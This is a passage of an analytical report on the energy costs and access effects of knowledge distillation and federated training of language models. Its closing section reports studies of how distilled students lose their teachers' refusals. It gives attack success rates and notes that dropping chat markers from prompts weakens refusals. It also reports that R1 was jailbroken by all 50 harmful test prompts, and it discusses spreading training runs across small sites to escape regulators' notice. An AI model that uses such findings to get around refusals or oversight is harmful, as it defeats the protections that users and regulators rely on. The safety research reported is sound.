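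The teacher's stage can use less energy. When Lambert and Luccioni cut the prompts for sequence distillation from about 7,000 to 3,500, energy use fell and quality stayed comparable. Longer answers from the teacher improved the student, but beyond moderate lengths, energy use rose faster than quality.

### How often a developer must reuse the teacher's outputs

The distilled students took slightly less energy to train than the ordinary ones, because the researchers ended each run when the student stopped improving, and the distilled students reached that point sooner. If many students are trained on the same stored set of teacher outputs, these small savings can add up to more energy than the teacher used.

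Ordinary training of N students uses N × E_ordinary. Distilling N students from one set of outputs uses E_teacher + N × E_distilled. The two are equal when

N = E_teacher / (E_ordinary − E_distilled)

For logit distillation into the smallest student, this is 11.00 / (6.30 − 5.20), or 10 students. The measured energies give the following thresholds.

| Student | Logit distillation | Sequence distillation |
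|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11.00 / 1.10 = 10 | 10.60 / 0.95 = 11.2 |
| 7 billion | 11.00 / 2.10 = 5.2 | 10.60 / 1.85 = 5.7 |
| 13 billion | 11.00 / 3.10 = 3.5 | 10.60 / 4.50 = 2.4 |

(The published paper has 23 in place of the 2.4. This must be a slip, because the paper's own formula and measurements give 2.4.)

Larger students reach the threshold sooner because each saves more energy. Trial runs also count towards it, so a developer who tests ten settings on one stored set reaches it with a single finished product, provided that ordinary training would have needed as many trials. But the formula compares only energy. A developer who passes the threshold with students of 7 or 13 billion parameters saves energy but gets clearly worse models. Only the smallest students were about as good as their ordinary counterparts, and they need the most reuse.

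### How many tokens a student must serve

The other way to recover the energy is to serve a smaller model. If making the student takes E_extra kWh more than the alternative, and each token it serves uses less energy than a token from the model it replaces, the break-even volume is

T = E_extra × 3,600,000 / (j_replaced − j_student)

where j is the energy per token in joules and the 3,600,000 converts kWh to joules. From the power drawn during evaluation, Lambert and Luccioni estimate 0.27 joules per token for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.68 for the 7-billion one and 1.44 for the 13-billion one.

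Suppose a company already runs a 7-billion-parameter model and distils a 1-billion-parameter student to replace it. Making the student takes 16.9 kWh, and running it saves 0.41 joules per token, so it recovers the energy used to make it after about 148 million tokens. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is 148,000 answers, which a busy service could give in a day. This break-even point depends heavily on what the company would otherwise use instead of the student.

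| The distilled 1-billion-parameter student replaces | Extra energy to make it | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| An existing 7-billion model | 16.9 kWh | 148 million tokens |
| An existing 13-billion model | 16.9 kWh | 52 million tokens |
| A 7-billion model that still needs fine-tuning | −2.6 kWh | It saves energy from the start |
| An ordinary 1-billion model | 9.9 kWh | Never |

The last row weakens the case for distillation. An ordinary 1-billion-parameter model uses just as little energy to run, took 7.0 kWh to make and scored almost the same. If it replaced the existing 7-billion-parameter model, it would save the energy used to make it after 61 million tokens. The saving in service comes from using a small model, and distillation contributes to it only if the small model would have been too weak for the job without it.

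In this study, distillation did not make that difference. The distilled 1-billion model reached a quality of 0.70 and the ordinary 7-billion one 0.90, so the figure of 148 million tokens is for a replacement that most users would notice. The calculation also assumes answers of equal length. The saving disappears if the student writes 2.5 times as many tokens per answer. In the experiments of Boizard and colleagues, reasoning made answers at least seven times as long.

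### Why the translation study's figures vary so widely

Attieh and colleagues apply the same break-even formula to carbon. Their teacher, a translation model, had 209 million parameters, and the students had 65 million and 16 million. They trained on 6 to 23 million sentence pairs from English into Spanish, Hindi or Icelandic.

When the models translated one sentence at a time, the students broke even with the teacher on energy after 0.04 to 2.2 million tokens, depending on the language, the student and the method. When the server handled many sentences together, as commercial services do, the Icelandic students broke even after 285 million to 3.75 billion tokens. For a 16-million-parameter student made with logit distillation, the break-even point rose from 0.44 million tokens to at least 285 million.

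Batching has this effect because it reduces the energy every model uses per token. A server that works on one sentence reads all the model's weights from memory for each token, while a server with a large batch reads them once for many sentences. If emissions per token fall to a hundredth for both teacher and student, so does the difference between them, and the student must serve a hundred times as many tokens to offset the same upfront emissions. A break-even figure measured without batching is therefore of little use to anyone planning to run a service. The team counts 100,000 tokens as roughly one novel, so 3.75 billion tokens are about 37,500 novels. A public translation site could reach that, but a small firm's internal tool might be replaced first.

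In the main experiments, the team counted all of the teacher's training toward the student's emissions. This does not affect these break-even figures, because an operator who served the teacher would have had to train it too. It matters when the alternative is a small model trained without a teacher, which generally had the lowest emissions before serving began. Only better translations can then justify distillation. They often did for the larger student, which came close to the teacher's quality, but the smaller student gained little in Icelandic.

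The researchers also distilled Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion, using 100,000 sentence pairs and leaving the teachers' original training out of the count. These students broke even after 8.7 to 13.2 million tokens. Running the teacher produced 90–98% of the emissions from making them, a much larger share than in the OLMo-2 experiments, probably because the student was so small and the researchers trained only an adapter. Quality was again uneven, with the best Spanish student scoring 80.8 on the translation measure against its teacher's 86.3, and one Icelandic student scoring 46.4 against its teacher's 42.4. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

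### Operations are a poor substitute for a meter

Researchers often estimate energy from the number of arithmetic operations, which they can calculate without running the model. In the earlier compute example, a 32-billion-parameter teacher needed more than ten times as much arithmetic as its 1-billion-parameter student. In Lambert and Luccioni's measurements, a teacher of that size used only 2.1 times as much energy as the student. Several passes over the training text would explain part of the gap between these ratios. Another part probably comes from the hardware, since a small model leaves much of a large chip idle while the chip still draws power. The 13-billion-parameter student likewise took only 5.3 times as much energy to train as the 1-billion-parameter one.

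Barba Roque and colleagues tested whether the number of operations a model performs predicts its energy use. They generated many small models for two tasks, finding duplicated code and finding security flaws, and measured the energy each used on a consumer graphics card. In the first task, operations did not predict energy. One model needed 0.2 billion operations per pass and used 8,001 joules on the test set, while another needed 2.4 billion and used 4,423 joules. In the second task, energy tended to rise with operations, but with large exceptions. The researchers suspect that the usual formula counts operations on padding (the filler that brings short inputs up to a fixed length), some of which the hardware can skip.

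They then searched for efficient students of a 220-million-parameter model that summarises code. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with the one a programmer wrote.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Size | Energy on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.229 | 830 MB | 82,396 J |
| Most accurate student | 0.199 | 114 MB | 13,600 J |
| Most efficient student | 0.194 | 157 MB | 8,059 J |

The 90% saving is for the student in the last row, which scores 15% lower. That student uses 41% less energy than the one above it despite being larger, so size can be a misleading guide to energy use. These savings leave out the energy used by the search, in which the team distilled a sample of students and measured each one repeatedly. Every run through the test set saves about 74,000 joules, or 0.02 kWh. If the search had used 10 kWh, the student would have to process the equivalent of that test set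 nearly 500 times to save as much energy. A tool that runs in thousands of programmers' editors would easily do that.

### Why federated training need not save energy

Federated training saves no arithmetic, and with many clients it may need more for equal quality. Waiting and communication come on top. Mehboob, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *PowerScale*, give the energy of one site in one round as

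E = P × (t_compute + α × t_communicate + β × t_idle)

where P is the site's power while computing. The two fractions α and β, set to 0.30 and 0.15 in the experiments, reflect the lower power of a chip that is communicating or waiting. Limiting a site's power doesn't change the first part, because the same work then takes proportionally longer.

In the earlier 10-billion-parameter example, with an exchange every 500 steps over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the client spent 56% of its time computing and 44% on transfers. If the chip draws 30% as much power during transfers as it does while computing, the transfers add 24% to its energy use. Newer designs that keep training during the transfer avoid most of this extra energy.

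Shen and colleagues argue that federated learning saves network energy because clients send small updates instead of raw data. That is plausible for a small model trained on a phone that holds many photographs. With a large language model, however, the updates can add up to more data than the training text. For the same 10-billion-parameter model, one update takes up 20 gigabytes, while 200 billion tokens of text, at about 4 bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes. After 40 uncompressed uploads, a single client has sent as much data as the entire text collection contains.

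Splitting work among machines can raise emissions even inside one building. When Attieh and colleagues distilled student translation models on four chips instead of one, emissions roughly tripled for the larger student and rose fivefold for the smaller, because the runs did not finish fast enough to offset the extra hardware. Models this small are poorly suited to four chips, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

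### Fewer watts for a longer time

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, so a 7.5-watt chip that needs 40 hours for a job uses more energy (300 watt-hours) than a 250-watt chip that does it in one hour (250 watt-hours). We can check Shen and colleagues' comparison using their calculation that about 30 recent iPhones match the peak speed of one H100. Thirty devices at 7.5 watts draw 225 watts, close to the data-centre chip's 250. This check is rough because the figures come from different chips. The iPhone calculation also uses 32-bit arithmetic, while language models mostly train in 16-bit formats, for which data-centre chips are several times faster.

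Phones gain less from avoiding data-centre cooling than the argument suggests. Shen and colleagues put cooling at 30–40% of a data centre's energy, but the Finnish site's PUE of 1.24 means that all overheads together used 19% of its energy.

Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge*. They trained the same 125-million-parameter language model for 100 steps on three devices.

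| Device | Power | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 10 W | 3,510 s | 9.75 Wh |
| Laptop | 15 W | 480 s | 2.00 Wh |
| A5000 graphics card | 220 W | 250 s | 15.28 Wh |

The phone drew 22 times less power than the graphics card but took 14 times as long, so it used only 1.6 times less energy. The laptop used 7.6 times less energy than the card. Small devices can therefore use less energy for the same work.

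The comparison is still weak evidence for a claim about large models. The A5000 is a workstation card, and by the rule of thumb for compute it performed about 2.5 trillion operations per second, a small fraction of its capacity, because a model of this size doesn't keep it busy. Xue and colleagues also compared devices on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which has to be split across several small devices. One graphics card used 152 watt-hours, 15 phones used 98 and 4 laptops used 27. This calculation assumes identical devices with steady links of 10 megabytes per second, and it includes the energy used by each device's wi-fi chip but not by the rest of the network. A fair test would compare real phones and laptops, with their dropouts and slow uploads, with a current data-centre chip running at full load.

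### What the federated measurements found

In *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues (2026) measured the energy of federated training with adapters. They fine-tuned models with 135 and 360 million parameters on computer log files, over 50 rounds of five clients each, and compared 10 local steps per round with 100. On two of the three types of chip, the shorter runs were about as accurate and used between an eighth and a sixth of the energy, always less than 1 kWh. The longer runs used at least 6.9 kWh on one of these chips and at least 5.6 kWh on the other.

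This shows that much of the extra training was wasted on that task. The number of rounds was fixed and the longer runs took ten times as many steps, so the results can't establish whether synchronising more often saves energy. To separate the effect of synchronisation frequency from that of the amount of training, the team would have had to compare 50 rounds of 100 steps with 500 rounds of 10. They would also have had to measure communication, but they didn't because all the clients were simulated on a single chip. The third type of chip, an A100, used the least energy but gave lower accuracy in every configuration for reasons the team could not explain, so the results can't be used to rank the hardware. The study also didn't include a run with all the data in one place.

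Mehboob and colleagues study training that is spread across many data centres because no single site has enough power. Their system, PowerScale, forms regional groups of sites based on the distance between them and each site's spare power. Sites in a group synchronise often over short links. Each group sends one combined update to the central server without waiting for other groups, and sends updates less often as training stabilises. If the available power changes, the system regroups the sites.

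In a simulation of 100 sites, PowerScale used 3.9 times less energy than plain federated averaging and reached the same accuracy sooner. Communication energy fell about tenfold and waiting energy about fifteenfold, while computing energy changed little. The total fell to about a quarter, so waiting and communication must have made up roughly three quarters or more of the baseline's energy. A DiLoCo run that computes most of the time would save far less energy this way.

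The simulation also weighted communication heavily. The main model was an image classifier with about 45 megabytes of weights, but the researchers set each update to 1.5 gigabytes to imitate larger models. On a small text model, the saving was 1.65-fold, and only 1.15-fold against a stronger baseline that chooses which sites take part. The simulation compared ways of running a distributed job and did not include training in a single data centre. The results therefore favour PowerScale over a wasteful federated design, but they don't show whether federation itself saves anything.

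### Idle hardware and clean grids

The better environmental arguments for federated training are about where the energy comes from and which hardware already exists. Xue and colleagues note that phones sit idle at least 75% of the time and that manufacture accounts for more than 80% of a phone's lifetime emissions, which occur whether or not the phone ever trains a model. They estimate that training on such devices instead of data-centre chips could cut emissions by a factor of four to eight.

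That estimate counts the manufacture of the data-centre chip but only the extra electricity used by the phone. This is fair if the phone would otherwise have been idle and if somebody buys fewer data-centre chips as a result. It is unfair if the data-centre chips also exist already, or if months of heavy use wear out the phone's battery and its owner replaces it early. The same reasoning applies inside data centres. With the Finnish figures above, raising a chip's busy time from 20% to 80% lowers its manufacturing share from 17 grams per hour to 4, so a federated run that fills gaps between other jobs has an advantage over one that needs new machines.

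The electricity supply can affect emissions more than any of the methods. In Ribeiro and colleagues' longest runs of the larger model, two chips used roughly 9 and 8 kWh, but the estimated emissions were 3.12 and 1.16 kilograms because the machines drew power from different grids. The first grid emitted about 0.34 kilograms per kWh, ten times as much as the Finnish grid. Moving a run from the first grid to Finland would cut its emissions to about a seventh, even if it then used 1.5 times as much energy.

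A developer could get the same benefit by running the whole job conventionally at the clean site. Federation helps only when no clean site has enough spare power for the whole job, or when the supply of clean power varies and the work can shift to match it. A grid's average emissions figure is too coarse for judging the second case, because it hides the difference between a sunny noon and a winter evening. It can also understate the emissions of a run on a clean grid with little spare power, where a gas plant may supply the extra demand.

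## Who can train and run models because of these methods

Supporters of federated learning and of knowledge distillation say these methods open language models to people outside the largest companies. That can mean joining a training run, training on data that its holders cannot pool, holding the weights of a capable model, or running one on modest hardware. A method can offer one of these without the others.

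Federated learning lets outsiders take part in training, and lets organisations train a model together on data they are not allowed to share. Distillation produces models small enough to run on ordinary computers. Neither method determines who owns the resulting model, which depends on whether the people in charge publish the weights.

A model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes and would fill six such cards. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts that to 36 gigabytes, which is still too much for one card. Open federated training can therefore produce a publicly available model that few people have the hardware to run.

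### Open training runs over the internet

The INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B runs show what outsiders have managed so far. The compute figures for the first two are estimates from the rule of thumb, and the figure for Pluralis-8B comes from its developers.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2024 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
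| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Operations | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Participants | 30 providers | At least 70 | 176 operators |
| Hardware per participating machine | 8 H100 chips | At least 8 B200 chips | Mostly one consumer card |
| Who could join | Approved providers | Anyone | Anyone who met the hardware minimum |

The company Prime Intellect organised the INTELLECT-1 training run in late 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies and individuals on three continents lent machines for 42 days, with up to 14 machines training at once. The run coped well when single machines left, but when four of twelve disappeared together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

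*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirement that participants be approved, so anyone could join the training run. The run used a blockchain to coordinate participants and reward useful contributions. In each round, a validator scored the updates and chose up to 20 of them, with an average of about 17. The hardware was expensive. At Epoch AI's price of $3 million for a rack of 72 similar chips, eight chips would cost about $330,000, though a participant could also rent them.

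Pluralis Research required much less of participants. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model's layers into seven stages, so that each machine held only one. A participant needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses. Pluralis admitted 208 of them over the course of the run, with about 60 machines training at a time.

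The contributors' machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which suggests professional or rented servers rather than typical home computers. Pluralis itself ran 44 of the roughly 100 machines. It handled the first and last stages alone and kept four machines in each of the five middle stages. The experiment shows that strangers with single graphics cards can contribute to a run of this size, but not that they can complete one without a company's help.

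Under the Pluralis design, people can also help train a model without owning a full copy of it. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own the model collectively, and they write that no single party possesses the full weights. In this run, however, Pluralis had machines in every stage and its own services saved copies of the model, so it could have assembled the full weights, while contributors to the middle stages could not. The organisers of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B published their weights, so people who contributed nothing own those models as much as the participants do.

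People can also take part through reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect's 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2, released in 2025, learned from answers generated across an open network (*INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Generating answers suits scattered machines because they can use a slightly outdated copy of the model while waiting for new weights. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and those generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. But the run started from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba, so volunteers improved a model that a large company had already paid to train.

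All three pre-training runs used public web text, which the organisers chose and divided among participants. Covenant's validator needed access to this text because it checked whether each update improved the model more on the participant's assigned portion than on other text, and penalised updates that did not. A hospital that kept its records private could not pass this check. The runs therefore provide evidence about pooling hardware, but not about training on data that organisations cannot share.

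### How good the resulting models are

Lidin and colleagues tested several base models with the same software and without worked examples in the prompts. Meta trained the LLaMA-2 family in its own data centres in 2023. K2 is a fully open model, also trained on a conventional cluster.

| | INTELLECT-1 | LLaMA-2-7B | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
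| Tokens | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 32.7 | 41.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 44.8 | 45.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.3 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 63.3 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is about as good as K2, the closest match in size and training tokens. After fine-tuning, Covenant's chat model scored higher than K2's on a test of following instructions (64.7 against 45.5) but lower on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0). The two models learned from different text, so small differences in their scores are weak evidence about the training method. A large loss in capability from training over the internet would probably still have shown up in these scores, and none did.

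Covenant-72B compares less well with recent models. Its chat model scored 40.9 on MMLU-Pro, while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student of Zhan and colleagues reached 46. The test conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the distilled model is about 40 times smaller. It also comes from a family trained on far more data, 36 trillion tokens in the case of Qwen3-8B. Most of the gap between open runs and commercial models seems to come from compute and data, which better networking does not supply.

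INTELLECT-1 was already behind when it was released. Jaghouar and colleagues compared it mostly with models from 2023. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 37.5 on MMLU, between the 35.1 and 46.9 of the first LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had trained on the same number of tokens. It trailed both on HellaSwag. On Epoch AI's capability index, it is level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from its own period that took a similar amount of compute to train. By that measure the organisers used their compute reasonably well, but INTELLECT-1 needs nearly seven times as much arithmetic per answer as the Qwen model.

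Avraham and colleagues report Pluralis-8B's training loss but no benchmark scores. The loss reached 2.41 and stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, while the public run continued to 60,000. The comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm over the first 27,000 steps. It does not measure any harm from compression, because both runs used the same compression. The public run also ended less than 40% of the way through its planned learning-rate schedule. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls, so finishing the schedule would probably have improved this one.

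These results also show how to judge announcements of very large decentralised models. Almost any group that can borrow enough memory can load a 100-billion-parameter model and run a few thousand training steps, which tests whether the software works. To support a claim that it has trained a model of that size, the group needs to report the number of training tokens and compare the model's scores with those of a conventional model.

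### How far open runs are from the frontier

Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis of internet training estimates that the largest open runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the open runs' compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew fivefold a year. If both trends held, the open runs would catch up in five and a half years.

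The two largest runs in the table above suggest slower growth in compute. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and their reports appeared 15 months apart. That is growth of about fivefold a year, which only keeps pace with the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the earlier, faster growth will continue.

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic ways of saving communication, and adding coarser and sparser updates might allow a model eight times as large. A larger number of participants would have its own cost. Extending the results of Charles and colleagues from eight clients to 10,000 suggests that such a run would need six times as much compute as a conventional one for the same quality. (That is a very long extrapolation.)

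The harder problem is finding enough chips. In late 2025 the largest active open network, Covenant AI's, had about a 300th of the useful computing power of a frontier data centre. Enough hardware exists worldwide, since even the largest data centres held less than 2% of all AI computing power. Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects to estimate how much of that hardware a network could attract.

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, had the largest computing network of its kind. At its peak speed, 100 days of training would come to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about what the original GPT-4 took.
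- Bitcoin's network contains roughly $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

Mining machines cannot train language models, so the Bitcoin figure shows only how much investment a reward can attract. Applying it to model training also means assuming that contributing to a model would pay as well as mining has. Epoch AI concludes that open networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

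### A ten-gigawatt run across company sites

Epoch AI also analysed whether a large company could split a frontier training run among its own sites. Its hypothetical network has data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, connected by a fibre-optic ring 4,800 kilometres long. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts and perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

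The calculation goes as follows.

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens gives about 1.8 million steps, so each step may take 4.8 seconds.
3. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites must exchange their gradients in under a quarter of a second.
4. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring, which leaves enough time for the data.
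5. Sending the gradients in about 190 milliseconds takes a link of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

Such a network would cost about $410 million. The buildings would cost $90 billion and the chips another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to the cost of the buildings alone. These figures leave out the effort of getting permits in many states. They also use the plants' spare capacity as a rough guide to what the region could supply, and don't assume that these particular plants would sell it.

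The sites in this plan exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training. A company that can afford the fibre doesn't need DiLoCo, although DiLoCo would let it use far less fibre. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, and to split their training when they cannot get enough power in one place.

Outsiders need low-communication training more than large companies do, but they can do less with it. They can use it to pool perhaps a few hundred chips. A company that already owns data centres can split a run across them, so the power available at one site no longer limits the run, and it can do this at a scale nobody else can reach. Even Prime Intellect went back to a conventional cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger run than INTELLECT-2. The methods let more people take part in training, but I see little in these figures to suggest that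 they narrow the gap between outsiders and the largest firms.

### Access through a teacher

Distillation has done more than federated learning for people who want to own and run a capable model. A developer who downloads an open-weight teacher can see its full output probabilities and keep using it indefinitely, because the publisher cannot recall the copies. Distillation can also require little hardware. Lambert and Luccioni made each of their students on a single H100 GPU. Users who don't want to train anything can download a finished student, such as one of the Qwen3 models or one that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

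This access depends on companies that can afford to train the teacher models and are willing to publish them. Open training runs also depend on these companies. To improve INTELLECT-1 after pre-training, Jaghouar and colleagues used token probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre. That stage, which also included other fine-tuning, raised INTELLECT-1's score on school mathematics from 8.1 to 38.6.

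Developers can use stronger teacher models through a paid interface, but on worse terms. They usually get only text, and the provider can raise the price, withdraw the model or close the account. Providers worry about this kind of distillation because the developer keeps the student model once it is trained.

### Distillation without permission

Providers of commercial models commonly forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of breaking this rule. These accusations are unconfirmed. The main evidence would be the providers' records of accounts and queries and the accused developers' training data, and outsiders cannot inspect either. A model giving its name as "ChatGPT" is weak evidence, because the public web contains many ChatGPT answers that any developer may have collected by accident.

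The practice is hard to detect because it requires relatively little text. DeepSeek trained its own R1 student models on 800,000 examples. Someone who wanted that many answers from a commercial model could send 800 requests from each of 1,000 accounts, which would look like ordinary business use. Copying a narrow skill can take far fewer examples, such as the 6,000 in the study by Gudibande and colleagues.

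A customer who breaks the terms of service breaches a contract, so the provider can close the account and may be able to sue. The contract binds only those who agreed to it, which excludes a developer who merely finds the same answers in a public dataset. Copyright is an uncertain remedy because American law protects works by human authors, and a model wrote the answers. Trade-secret law fits poorly with text that the provider sells to any customer, though it may fit better where someone has bypassed technical protections to obtain hidden reasoning. A common reply to the accusations is that the laboratories trained their own models on other people's writing without asking, which is a fair criticism of their consistency but doesn't release a customer from a contract.

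Strictly enforcing rules against copying teacher models would protect the companies that pay for them, but would also stop small developers and researchers from using the best ones. Unauthorised copying spreads capability more widely, but the copies may not refuse requests that the teacher would refuse.

### Whether scattered training escapes regulation

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that frontier training happens in a few very large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. Epoch AI points out that training over thousands of scattered computers would undermine this assumption. Rules that depend on finding large sites would then cover only models too big for a decentralised network to train.

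The usual reply is that large runs remain visible wherever they take place. The ten-gigawatt plan needs 23 construction sites, power contracts and $150 billion worth of chips. Open runs are conspicuous because they have to recruit strangers. Public dashboards showed the progress of INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B, and a blockchain recorded Covenant-72B's participants. These runs also had central points where an authority could intervene. Covenant's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and Pluralis issued every machine a credential and could decline to renew it.

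Spreading hardware across many sites does little to hide a training run the size of today's open ones. Covenant-72B had at most 20 participants at a time, or about 160 chips if each had the minimum number. That many chips fit into three racks in an ordinary building. The same estimate can be made for larger runs of 100 days using Epoch AI's assumptions for current hardware.

| Training run | Racks | Power | Price of the racks |
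|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ operations (original GPT-4) | 21 | 4 megawatts | $64 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 540 | 105 megawatts | $1.6 billion |

A training run on the scale of GPT-4 now fits in one modest site, and it would exceed the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Inspectors who look only for very large buildings would miss such a run, whether or not it used federated learning.

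Spreading the hardware across many sites matters more for a training run like Grok 4's. Twenty sites drawing 5 megawatts each might avoid the attention that a single 105-megawatt site attracts, and low-communication training removes the need for conspicuous fibre between them. The user would probably be a wealthy company or a state rather than a network of volunteers. It would still have to buy 540 racks, or more to make up for idle time and the loss of quality. Records of who buys advanced chips would therefore be more useful for detecting such a run than a search for large buildings.

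Finding a run is also easier than deciding who is responsible for it. A regulator would know whom to approach about each of the three open runs, because a named company supplied the software, chose the training text and controlled how contributions entered the model. If a network ran without such a company, its participants might each hold a fragment of the model and live under different laws.

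## Whether a student keeps its teacher's refusals

Distillation can weaken a model's refusals even when every prompt is harmless and the teacher behaves well.

### How refusals get lost

The simplest reason a student does not keep its teacher's refusals is that training prompts for a skill such as mathematics or coding rarely include dangerous requests, so the student sees few refusals. A student that started as a raw pre-trained model will rarely refuse unless it gets separate safety training.

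Many students start as finished chat models that already refuse harmful requests, and further training can overwrite that behavior. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, argue that safety training after pre-training is often shallow. It uses comparatively little data and changes the weights only modestly, so later updates, such as those that improve mathematics, can undo it. Ordinary fine-tuning carries the same risk, so an experiment needs a control to show how much of the damage comes from distillation.

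A student may also learn how its teacher words refusals without learning which requests to refuse. The teacher refuses because of what an answer could be used for, but the student trains only on the resulting text, which might include an apology, a reason and an offer of safer help. It can then refuse requests like those in its training data but answer the same requests when they are reworded or translated. It may also refuse harmless requests that contain an alarming word.

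### What to compare the student with

The claim that distillation made a model less safe can rest on any of three comparisons.

| The student compared with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Its teacher | How much of the teacher's behaviour the student lacks |
| Its own starting model | What distillation added or removed |
| A same-size model with ordinary safety training | Whether distillation is a good way to make a safe model of that size |

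A raw model that learns from a careful teacher will probably refuse more often than it did before, but less often than the teacher. Most studies report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, so lower is better.

### Distilling on harmless instructions

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) compared students with the same models before distillation. Each student was a chat model with 2 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma or Qwen family, and its teacher was a larger chat model from the same family. They trained the students on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. Training gave equal weight to the correct answers and the teacher's probabilities, and changed only an adapter. As a control, they fine-tuned the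 same models on the same data without a teacher.

Chat models normally receive text with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The researchers trained some models with these markers and others without, but tested every model with them. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on two sets of harmful requests.

| Model and test | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning, with markers | Distillation, with markers | Distillation, no markers |
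|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

Distillation with markers made every model less safe, although the data contained nothing harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced safety about as much in four of the six rows, and distillation was clearly worse only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench. Much of the loss of safety therefore seems to come from further training on harmless chats, with or without a teacher.

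Leaving out the markers preserved most refusals, but the students improved less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a chat model's refusals depend on the markers, and that training on thousands of harmless examples in the same format weakens this link. They also measured how much distillation changed the direction in the network's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In Gemma, the direction's similarity to the original was 0.53 with markers and 0.99 without them, where 1 means unchanged. In Llama it was 0.97 without markers, yet HarmBench attack success rose from 12% to 30%, so preserving this direction does not guarantee that refusals are preserved.

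The researchers suggest training without markers and deploying with them, but this protection depends partly on whether the prompts include the markers. When they left the markers out of the test prompts, the Qwen student trained without markers answered 57.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 54.1% for the student trained with them and 44.9% for the starting model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the markers, so testing only in the standard format could make a student trained without them look safer than it is.

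### The DeepSeek reasoning students

DeepSeek distilled six models from R1, whose own refusals were fairly weak. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company rates R1's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o from May 2024, and better with an external risk-control system. Robust Intelligence, a subsidiary of Cisco, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and all 50 succeeded.

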